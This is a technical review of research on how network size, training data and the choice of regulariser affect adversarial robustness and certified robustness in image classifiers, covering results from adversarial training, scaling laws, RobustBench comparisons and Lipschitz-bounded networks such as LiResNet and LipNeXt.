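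Adversarial training lets researchers measure the effect of size at perturbation budgets where undefended networks all score zero. In most of these measurements, larger networks are more accurate under attack. How much more accurate depends on how strongly the developer penalises unstable predictions and how much training data there is, and either of these can matter more than the parameter count.

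### The objective and the training loop

Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of adversarial training in 2014. They trained a network on a mixture of clean digits and digits attacked with FGSM, and its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Mądry and colleagues later wrote the goal as a single problem with two levels:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

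Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and the average is over images x with labels y. The maximum inside the brackets is the highest loss the attacker can cause on one image. If this loss is close to zero on every image, no perturbation within the budget fools the network.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network's current parameters, starting from a random point within the budget.
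3. Holding the perturbations fixed, compute how the loss on the attacked images changes with each parameter.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower that loss, then discard the attacked images.

Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies the third step for smooth functions, even though the best perturbation changes whenever the parameters do. If each perturbation maximises the loss, then lowering the loss at those perturbations also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because ReLU networks aren't smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

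The attack used in training has to be reasonably strong. When the perturbation budget was large, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples learned to handle only the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, and had no robustness to PGD. Training against stronger attacks takes much more compute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that an update with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary update.

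### Fitting a ball around each point

Ordinary training requires the correct label only at each training image, while adversarial training requires it everywhere within ε of the image. Mądry and colleagues illustrate the difference with points on a plane, and a numerical version of their example shows what the extra capacity is used for.

Suppose each input has two values, u and v. Two examples of class A lie at (0, 1) and (4, 1), and one example of class B lies at (2, 0). The straight line v = 0.5 separates the classes, so a linear classifier is enough. Now let an attacker change each value by up to 0.6. The attacker can move each point anywhere within a square with sides of 1.2. The A squares reach down to v = 0.4, and the B square, which sits between them, reaches up to v = 0.6. The squares don't overlap, but no straight line can separate the A squares from the B square.

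A boundary that bends can. The score

v − 1 + 0.5 × |u − 2|

is positive throughout both A squares and negative throughout the B square. A ReLU network needs two hidden neurons to compute |u − 2|, which the linear classifier did without. If the attacker could change each value by only 0.4, the straight line would still do, so the extra capacity a task requires depends on the budget as well as on the data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values instead of two, and the boundary may have to bend around the images in a great many directions.

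### Networks too small to learn

Mądry and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3. Their smallest CNN had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 neurons in the layer after that, and they repeatedly doubled all three numbers. Ordinary training produced accurate classifiers even at small sizes, but small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

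The loss function suggests why a small network might learn to ignore the image. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on every image, and no attack can raise it. A network that reads clean digits well but gives the correct digit a probability of 0.01 under attack has a loss of 4.6. If a small network can't bend its decision boundary around the images, it gets a lower loss in adversarial training by ignoring them. This explains why robust accuracy was about 10 percent before it jumped at around 200,000 parameters in the results that Bubeck and Sellke compared with their law of robustness.

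Above that size, the loss on attacked training images kept falling as the networks grew. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had already reported a similar trend on ImageNet, for models between half and twice the normal size. Without adversarial training, a model of intermediate size was the most robust. With it, robustness to one-step attacks rose with size over the whole range, and robustness to iterative attacks mostly did too. The largest models were almost as accurate on one-step attacked images as on clean ones, but training on one-step examples can produce resistance to one-step attacks only.

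Depth also improves robustness under adversarial training. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained ResNets on ImageNet against a 30-step PGD attack and tested them with 2,000 steps. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while in ordinary training it raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. Ordinary training gained little from layers beyond about 200, but under adversarial training robust accuracy was still rising at 638. They concluded that networks considered deep for clean images still underfit adversarial ones.

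Their accuracy figures look high for a perturbation budget of 16/255, which is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10 and four times the usual one for ImageNet. The attack had to make the network assign each image to one randomly chosen class out of 1,000, which is much harder than causing any error. The figures are useful for comparing their networks with one another, but they are not comparable with AutoAttack results.

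The same experiments also showed a much larger effect unrelated to size. A 152-layer ResNet trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images had 20.9 percent robust accuracy, and removing the clean images from training raised this to 39.2 percent. Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch. Clean and attacked images produce different means and variances, so statistics computed over the mixture suit neither. Keeping separate statistics for the two kinds of image raised robust accuracy to 38.3 percent with the clean images still included, a gain more than seven times as large as that from adding 186 layers.

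### Accuracy and stability

The deeper ResNets also classified clean images better. After adversarial training, the 638-layer version had 68.7 percent clean accuracy, 6.1 points more than the 152-layer version, so some of the gain in robust accuracy may reflect better classification overall.

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) separated the two conditions an image must meet to count towards robust accuracy. The network must classify the clean image correctly, and no perturbation within the budget may change its answer. They call the share of images that meet the second condition perturbation stability. It doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a useless network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable.

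They also rewrote the training objective so that each part has its own term:

clean loss + λ × (largest rise in loss within the budget)

With λ = 1, the clean loss cancels and the formula becomes the objective of Mądry and colleagues. A larger λ puts more weight on stability. Wu and colleagues ran most of their tests with TRADES, an established variant that replaces the rise in loss with a measure of how far the attack shifts the network's predicted probabilities. Its designers had recommended λ = 6, and developers commonly tuned λ on a small network and then reused that value for large ones.

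Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10 at 1, 5 and 10 times the basic width, so the widest had roughly a hundred times as many parameters as the narrowest. They trained each width three times at each of six values of λ and attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The table gives the results for λ = 6 and for the λ that gave each width its highest robust accuracy.

| Width | λ | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
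|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At λ = 6, wider networks classify clean images more accurately but are less stable. Between widths 1 and 5, the gain in accuracy far outweighs the loss of stability. Between widths 5 and 10, the two roughly cancel, so extra width appears to stop helping. But when each network is trained at its own best setting, the width-10 network beats the width-5 network by 0.8 points. Greater width lowered stability at every value of λ tested.

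In the last three rows, all three widths have a stability of about 72 percent after tuning, so nearly all of the difference in their robust accuracy comes from clean accuracy. In this experiment, greater size let the network get more answers right but didn't make its predictions harder to change.

λ matters even more for the original objective of Mądry and colleagues. At λ = 1, the width-5 network was slightly ahead of the width-10 network, by 50.9 percent to 50.1 percent. At λ = 2, the width-10 network led by 55.8 percent to 54.1 percent. Wu and colleagues tried no value above 2, so the widest network might have gained from an even heavier penalty.

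### Why wider networks are less stable

Wu and colleagues explain the drop in stability through the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the loss anywhere within the perturbation budget around an image. A steeper slope lets a perturbation of the same size raise the loss further. For a fully connected ReLU network with H layers of m neurons, they prove that the slope is at most of order √(mH). Making the layers ten times as wide multiplies this bound by about 3.2.

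The proof doesn't fully support the explanation built on it, because it gives only an upper bound on the slope, and the later bound by Zhu and colleagues doesn't keep rising with width. The proof also assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values and that training never changes the first and last layers. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured the slope, taking the largest input gradient across the ten attack steps of each training iteration. This gradient was generally larger in wider networks throughout training. That measurement and the stability column in the table support the trend better than the proof does.

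They propose raising λ with width. Searching for the best value on a wide network is slow, so they devised a rule that sets it automatically. The developer first tunes λ on a narrow network and records the ratio between the clean loss and the robustness term at the end of training. While a wide network trains, the rule raises λ when the network's ratio is too low compared with the recorded one and lowers λ when it is too high. For the width-10 network, the rule arrived at λ = 16.4 and a robust accuracy of 56.46 percent, about the same as the full search found. The rule took 50 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), compared with 192 for the search.

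The improvement also persisted under stronger attacks. Under AutoAttack, the width-10 network trained with the rule kept 54.7 percent accuracy, compared with 53.1 percent for the published TRADES network of the same size. With additional unlabelled training images, a 28-layer network reached 60.0 percent at width 10 and 61.8 percent at width 20.

The hundredfold increase in parameters added 6.4 points with λ fixed at 6 and 8.4 points with λ tuned, so any study that trains small and large networks with the same λ may understate the benefit of size.

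### More parameters need more data

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, stability on new images also fell as training went on, because the networks fit the attacked training images more and more closely. Robust accuracy therefore peaked and then declined, while clean accuracy held up. A larger network can fit the training set even more closely, so one might expect overfitting to cancel the benefit of size.

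Overfitting isn't always harmful in theory. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* proves that a simplified two-layer transformer can fit its attacked training data almost perfectly and still make few errors on attacked new data. Each input in the proof is a set of patches, one of which carries the signal for its class while the others are noise. The error under attack is at most

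exp(−C × d × SNR² × (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

where d is the number of values per patch, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, τ is the budget and ‖μ‖ is the strength of the signal. A budget half as large as the signal cuts the exponent to a quarter. The theorem requires d to grow faster than the square of the number of training examples, a condition that CIFAR-10 is nowhere near meeting with 3,072 values per image and 50,000 images. It also doesn't compare models of different sizes.

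In practice, researchers have addressed this problem by adding training data. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 models on CIFAR-10. They varied the size of the WideResNet from 36 to 266 million parameters, along with the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training, and whether training included a million images from a generative model. The choice of loss and regularisation made a large difference to the results without the generated images, but adding them made those choices matter less and model size matter more.

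*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that, for three models on CIFAR-10, enlarging the training set helped far more than using more compute on a training set of fixed size.

Debenedetti and colleagues then asked how far compute alone can go. They sorted their models by training compute, took the most robust one at each level, and fitted the curve

robust accuracy = 50.86 × compute^0.01

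The exponent is so small that ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 10^0.01, or 1.023, which would take a network from 60 to 61.4 percent. Going from 60 to 90 percent would take 1.5^100, or about 4 × 10^17, times the compute. That last estimate is very uncertain because the exponent has only one significant digit. An exponent of 0.015 could also have been rounded to 0.01, and it would cut the estimate by a factor of nearly a million.

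The curve also combines different ways of using compute, including larger networks, longer training and more attack steps, so it doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count. Debenedetti and colleagues trained each configuration once. When they tried to reproduce a published network with 63.58 percent robust accuracy, they got 59.92 percent with what appeared to be the same settings. This unexplained difference is more than twice the gain their curve predicts from ten times the compute.

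### A scaling law with three variables

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a more detailed law. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, so that a network rarely saw the same image twice. The images came from generators of varying quality. The measure of quality was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of artificial and real images and equals zero when they match. The basic form of the law is

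loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the error from having too small a network, the second is the error from having too few images, and E is what remains when both are unlimited. Image quality enters by changing B and E. The loss is a TRADES loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images.

The law says how to divide a fixed amount of compute. Training a WideResNet for one pass over the data takes about 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations. For language models without adversarial training, the usual estimate is 6 × N × D. Most of the difference comes from convolution, which uses each weight at many positions in the image, and from the attack, which accounts for a factor of about nine. Since compute depends on the product of N and D, doubling the network means halving the data. The loss is lowest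 when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

because at that point moving a little compute from one side to the other gains nothing. The best parameter count then grows as compute^a, with a = β/(α + β), and the best number of images grows as compute^(1 − a).

With high-quality images, the fitted exponent a was between 0.47 and 0.56, so parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the network should be about three times as large and train on about three times as many images. With the worst generator, a rose to 0.73. More poor-quality images don't help much, so it is better to use extra compute on a larger network.

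By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and 70.7 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, was too large. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and it reached 71.6 percent. By the law's estimate, halving the parameter count from its best value takes only about 10 percent more training compute, if the developer also uses about 2.2 times as many images. A developer who will run the network many times would often accept this, because a smaller network takes less compute to run.

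Bartoldson and colleagues used a larger compute budget to train WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million images. The model reached 73.7 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7 percent on clean images. The same design has 267 million parameters at 70 layers and 316 million at 82, so the 94-layer version has about 365 million.

The law predicts that further progress will be slow and will stop near 90 percent, which is roughly human performance. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 floating-point operations, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. That would take 25,000 modern AI chips about 3,000 years. By the formula above, the 94-layer network took about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, so matching people would take about 700 million times as much computation. If the increase were split equally between parameters and images, the network would have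 roughly ten trillion parameters, even though the task has only ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels.

The 10^30 figure comes from taking curves fitted to one family of networks and extending them by almost nine orders of magnitude. A better architecture or training method would change the constants, so the figure shouldn't be read as a forecast. It mainly shows that enlarging present methods is a very compute-intensive way to gain robustness.

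### Images that no longer fit their labels

The ceiling near 90 percent could have come from a flaw in the fitted curve. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. GPT-4 and three members of the research team classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the clean versions.

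If people would classify all of the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set is 90.46 percent, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4's is 85.31 percent. Some attacked pictures of horses or deer no longer look like horses or deer, so a classifier that agreed with people would be marked wrong on them.

Bartoldson and colleagues call such images invalid. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers, human or GPT-4, got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, or 7.3 percent of the test set. In 39 percent of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, usually because the attack had added something that looked like the wrong class. The rest were unclear. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7 to 79.5 percent and the human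 average from 90.5 to 96.5 percent.

The study is small, and its participants had helped build the network. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions of the images, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. The attack targeted the network, so the 90 percent figure measures how readable the images remain to people. An attacker who could compute a person's gradients might do much more damage.

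The ceiling depends on the attacker's budget. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half of its range can turn every image uniform grey, making it impossible to classify. The ceiling may also depend on the network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Guy Gaziv and colleagues in which attacks computed on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks computed on ordinary ones. As networks become larger and more robust, invalid images could therefore make up a growing share of their remaining errors, and a benchmark that keeps the original labels would understate the benefit of size.

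### The same method at several sizes

In May 2026, WideResNet-94-16 was still the most robust CIFAR-10 network in Croce and colleagues' RobustBench model list, and the 79-million-parameter network was third. Several groups each submitted networks of different sizes trained by the same method, which allows a fairer comparison of sizes than the overall ranking does.

Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), Sven Gowal and colleagues (2021) and Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on artificial images. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for three network sizes.

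| Method | ResNet-18, about 11 million | WideResNet-28-10, 36 million | WideResNet-70-16, 267 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 56.7% | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 58.5% | 63.4% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | not listed | 67.3% | 70.7% |

Every increase in size helped. Tripling the parameters from the first column to the second added four to five points, and a further sevenfold increase added about three. Rebuffi and colleagues also trained a 106-layer version, which has roughly 410 million parameters by the same arithmetic as before, and gained only another 0.4 points.

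Other changes raised robust accuracy more than increasing size did. When Gowal and colleagues trained WideResNet-70-16 in 2020, it reached 65.9 percent robust accuracy with additional images and 57.1 percent without them. The best result for WideResNet-28-10, which has 36 million parameters, rose from 59.5 percent with a 2019 method to 67.7 percent with a 2023 one. Trained by the 2023 method, it is more robust than any of the 267-million-parameter networks that Rebuffi, Gowal and their colleagues trained in 2021.

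### ImageNet, with and without the gradients

The pattern on ImageNet is similar. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compares nine defended networks from RobustBench and reports these accuracies under AutoAttack at 4/255, grouped by training method.

| Network | Trained by | Parameters | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Salman and colleagues | 11.7 million | 25.3% |
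| ResNet-50 | Salman and colleagues | 25.6 million | 35.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | Salman and colleagues | 68.9 million | 38.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Liu and colleagues | 88.6 million | 55.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Liu and colleagues | 197.8 million | 58.5% |
| Swin-B | Liu and colleagues | 87.8 million | 56.2% |
| Swin-L | Liu and colleagues | 196.5 million | 59.6% |

Hadi Salman and colleagues used plain adversarial training. Liu and colleagues added pretraining on a large dataset, strong data augmentation and averaging of the weights during training. Within each family the larger network is more robust, but the difference between the families is far too large for size to explain. A small transformer with 22.8 million parameters and a modified first stage reached 48.1 percent, ten points more than the Wide ResNet with three times as many parameters. The largest of the nine systems, a combination of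 two networks with 394 million parameters in total, came second to Swin-L, which has half as many.

The benefit of size is smaller when measured by attack success rate than by robust accuracy. From Swin-B to Swin-L, robust accuracy rose by 3.4 points, while AutoAttack's success rate fell from 27.1 to 26.0 percent. For ConvNeXt, robust accuracy rose by 2.7 points and the success rate fell from 28.0 to 26.0 percent. Much of the gain in robust accuracy therefore seems to come from classifying more clean images correctly, as it did in Wu and colleagues' experiments with width.

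Djilani and colleagues also ran 14 black-box attacks on 5,000 images. Using the large versions of ConvNeXt and Swin instead of the base versions had no clear effect on the attacks' success rates. Square Attack, the strongest of the 14, succeeded on 8.9 percent of images for ConvNeXt-B and 8.6 percent for ConvNeXt-L, and on 8.7 percent for both versions of Swin. Most of the other attacks succeeded on close to 1 percent of images at both sizes, and a few were slightly more successful against the larger network.

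Size may also protect against attackers who don't have the parameters. A success rate of 1 percent leaves little room for improvement, and a change of 0.1 points is about five images. Among the less robust ResNets, where there was more room, Square Attack's success rate fell with size, from 20.6 to 16.1 to 15.1 percent.

The black-box attacks were weak partly because most of them took their gradients from undefended surrogate networks. When Djilani and colleagues used adversarially trained surrogates instead, the success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.3 to 12.6 percent for BASES, an attack that combines several surrogates, and from 0.5 to 8.2 percent for GHOST. An attacker without access to Swin-L can download a smaller robust network and succeed about ten times as often as with an undefended one, but only about half as often as AutoAttack does with Swin-L's own gradients.

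## Do provable guarantees improve with size?

Attacks give only an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer on a particular input, and certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate. If a network keeps 60 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and has a certified accuracy of 45 percent at the same budget, its true robust accuracy lies between the two, and no future attack within that budget can reduce the network's accuracy below 45 percent.

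The lower bound can be loose as well. A missing certificate doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists, so certified accuracy can rise because the network has become more robust or because the proof has become tighter. A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right, since a network that is confidently wrong about an image can be certified to stay wrong (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

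Exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites methods that needed up to five minutes per image on a small ResNet and left at least a fifth of the images undecided. Guarantees for large networks therefore come from two methods that need less computation. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a majority vote of the network's predictions, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. The other method is to build a network whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance.

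### From a score gap to a safe radius

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves further than its input. Suppose this holds, in the L2 norm, for a network's whole list of class scores, and an attacker moves the image by a distance r. The winning score falls by a and a rival score rises by b. The list as a whole moves by at most r, so

a² + b² ≤ r²

The gap between the two scores shrinks by a + b. This sum is largest when a and b are both r/√2, which makes it √2 × r. The rival can't overtake as long as √2 × r is smaller than the gap, so the answer is safe within

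radius = (top score − second score) / √2

If the Lipschitz constant is L instead of 1, the radius is also divided by L.

Suppose a network scores a photograph 0.9 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", with every other class lower. The gap is 0.4 and the safe radius is 0.283. Researchers usually report certified accuracy at radii of 36/255 (0.141), 72/255 (0.282) and 108/255 (0.424). This photograph just passes at 72/255 but fails at 108/255, which requires a gap of 0.6.

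The calculation needs only the scores from one ordinary run of the network. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute. Randomised smoothing takes about 100,000 extra runs per image to keep the chance of a false certificate to 0.1 percent, so researchers usually test it on only 500 to 1,000 images. However, smoothing has often certified a larger share of the images tested. In a CIFAR-10 comparison in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023), the best smoothing method certified 79.3 percent of images at a radius of 0.25, while the paper's own Lipschitz network certified 69.5 percent.

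### Why orthogonal weights are expensive

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the most the matrix can stretch any input. Orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, so their constant is exactly 1. They also preserve the distances between images, whereas a layer that shrinks those distances also shrinks the score gaps.

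Small errors in the layers' bounds multiply. If each bound is 10 percent too high, the bound for a 30-layer network is about 17 times too high, and every certified radius is too small by the same factor.

Ordinary training steps don't keep a layer's weights orthogonal. Developers can add a penalty that pulls the weights back towards orthogonality, but this only makes them approximately orthogonal. Converting unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix guarantees orthogonality, but the conversion has to run in every layer at every training step. Convolutions are even harder to keep orthogonal, and several methods do it by applying a Fourier transform to each layer's input and reversing it afterwards. Hu, Zou and colleagues found that networks with orthogonal convolutions didn't easily fit in memory at ImageNet's image size.

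Standard transformers can't be certified with a Lipschitz bound, because attention has no Lipschitz constant. Attention computes its weights from the same input it applies them to, so its output can change arbitrarily fast as the input changes. When Hu, Zou and colleagues substituted a Lipschitz version of attention, the network certified 56.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 36/255, about ten percentage points below their convolutional network. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

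### Early gains from size

On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, one of the smaller certified networks outperformed one of the largest. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, compared their Sandwich network, which has 39 million parameters, with published results for SLL X-Large, which has 1.1 billion. Sandwich certified 24.7 percent of images at a radius of 36/255, and SLL X-Large certified 23.0 percent. Sandwich also did better at the two larger radii and on clean images.

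A tighter bound probably explains much of this. Wang and Manchester fitted both designs to a simple curve with a permitted slope of 10 and searched for the steepest slope each one reached. Sandwich reached 94 percent of the limit and SLL 68 percent, so SLL was less flexible than it needed to be for the same guarantee.

Size still helped within the SLL design, where going from 167 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised certified accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 19.5 to 23.0 percent. On CIFAR-100, an SLL network with 236 million parameters reached 36.5 percent, compared with 35.3 percent for a Sandwich network with 26 million.

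Hu, Zou and colleagues looked for a design that could use more layers. An ordinary residual block adds its input x to the output of a small network, g(x). If both have length 1, the usual bound on the length of their sum is 2, which is correct only if they point in the same direction. In many dimensions they are more typically at right angles, which gives a length of 1.41. Over 12 blocks, the bound would be 4,096 and the true stretch 64. Their network, LiResNet, replaces g with a single convolution and moves the nonlinear step outside the block, which makes the block's Lipschitz constant easy to calculate accurately.

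An ordinary convolutional network certified 64.0 percent of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation radius of 36/255 with 6 blocks and 59.2 percent with 12, and its training failed with 18. LiResNet improved from 65.5 percent with 6 blocks to 66.9 percent with 30, and remained at 66.9 percent with 36 blocks. A wider and deeper version with 49 million parameters certified only 2.5 points more than one with 5 million. LiResNet also produced the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet, for 35.0 percent of images at a radius of 36/255.

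These networks underfit CIFAR-10's training images, even at large sizes where ordinary networks can memorise them. One reason, given in Leino (2023), *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, is that a certificate can match the true distance to the boundary only if the score rises at a constant rate from the boundary to the image. In a two-dimensional example, two hidden neurons were enough to draw a robust boundary, but certifying nearly all the points took about a hundred times as many. Certification can therefore require many more parameters than robustness does, on top of any that the universal law of robustness implies.

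Hu, Leino and colleagues found more effective places to add parameters. Adding eight large fully connected layers near the end of LiResNet raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.0 to 73.4 percent, and making these layers orthogonal raised it to 75.6 percent. Generated training data helped more, raising the finished network's certified accuracy from 69.2 percent with only real images to 78.1 percent when an image generator supplied three quarters of each batch. Hu and colleagues suspect that generated images help because they are easier to classify, so the network wastes less capacity on difficult cases. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) also concludes that developers who use generated data can enlarge certified networks with little risk of overfitting.

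### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) described certified networks with up to two billion parameters. These networks omit the conversion to orthogonal matrices and the convolutions, which took the most computation in earlier designs.

LipNeXt's weight matrices start out orthogonal, and each training step rotates them slightly. The optimiser takes the ordinary gradient and keeps only the part that runs along the set of orthogonal matrices. From this it forms a matrix A whose entries change sign when its rows and columns are swapped. The exponential of such a matrix is always a rotation, so the update

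new weights = old weights × exp(A)

stays orthogonal. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but large networks train with small steps, so A is small and a few terms are enough:

exp(A) ≈ I + A + A²/2

Here I is the identity matrix. The method adds one or two more terms when A is larger and computes the full exponential only when the norm of A is at least 1.

The approximation isn't quite a rotation. For a turn of 0.03 radians in two dimensions, it stretches lengths by about one part in ten million. Ten thousand such steps would stretch them by 0.1 percent, and the certificates would no longer be strictly valid. The method therefore replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data. Leaving out this correction lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2 to 72.3 percent.

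A network also has to combine information from neighbouring parts of the image, which convolutions normally do. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its filter has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image, possibly reversing the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. It moves a sixteenth of the channels up one position, a sixteenth each down, left and right, and leaves the rest in place. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels before the shift and its inverse unmixes them afterwards, so each block shifts a different combination. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2 to 53.6 percent.

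The remaining operations are mostly plain matrix multiplications, which run reliably in fast 16-bit arithmetic. On eight GPUs, the one-billion-parameter version took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while BRONet, an earlier 86-million-parameter design that uses Fourier transforms, took 10.5 minutes.

The table gives LipNeXt's certified accuracy at three radii on the smaller datasets.

| Dataset | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
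|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 plus generated images | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-10 plus generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 million | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

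On ImageNet, they trained separate networks for a radius of 36/255 and a radius of 1. Doubling the parameters from one to two billion raised certified accuracy from 40.3 to 41.2 percent at the smaller radius and from 21.1 to 22.4 percent at the larger one. LiResNet had reached 14.2 percent at a radius of 1.

### Do the gains continue?

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report "non-saturating gains" from size. The best evidence comes from 32-layer networks trained at five widths on a 400-class subset of ImageNet. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9 to 24.5, 26.2, 28.2 and 30.0 percent as the network grew from about 64 million to one billion parameters. Each doubling added between 1.6 and 2.0 points.

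Larger networks did not always certify more images. Without generated images, the larger CIFAR-10 network certified fewer images than the smaller one at 72/255 and 108/255, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute to overfitting. Extra depth also stopped helping. At a fixed width, a 64-layer network certified 26.9 percent of the 400-class images and a 128-layer network certified 26.8 percent. In another of their comparisons, a network with the same depth and width as the 128-layer one certified 28.9 percent, and they don't explain the difference. That 2.1-point difference is larger than the gain from any of the doublings in width, so the smaller differences between sizes may not be reliable.

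Extra training data can still make up for a large difference in size. The 86-million-parameter BRONet, trained with generated images, certified 40.7 percent of ImageNet images at a radius of 36/255, slightly more than the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained without them.

Much of the benefit of size again comes from classifying more images correctly. On the 400-class subset, the smallest of the five networks certified 57 percent of the images it classified correctly, and the largest certified 58 percent. Clean accuracy rose from 40.5 to 51.7 percent, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement in certified accuracy. Wu, Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in adversarially trained networks.

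### Are the guarantees worth having?

The certified radii are small. An L2 change of 36/255 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour photograph alters each value by less than a tenth of a grey level, and a change of 1 alters it by about two thirds of a level. The usual L-infinity budget for ImageNet, 4/255, allows an L2 change of up to about 6.

Each certificate also covers only one norm. An L2 guarantee implies only a weak L-infinity guarantee. Covering the usual L-infinity radius of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image requires an L2 radius of 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the table. Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that converting L2 guarantees from randomised smoothing has given some of the best certified L-infinity results. Neither kind of guarantee covers an attacker who rotates the picture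 or puts a sticker on the object.

Provable guarantees lower clean accuracy more on some tasks than on others. With 512 million parameters and generated data, LipNeXt classifies 92.7 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, two percentage points fewer than an ordinary WideResNet. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter version reaches 57.0 percent clean accuracy when trained for the small radius and 41.0 percent when trained for the large one, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 77 percent.

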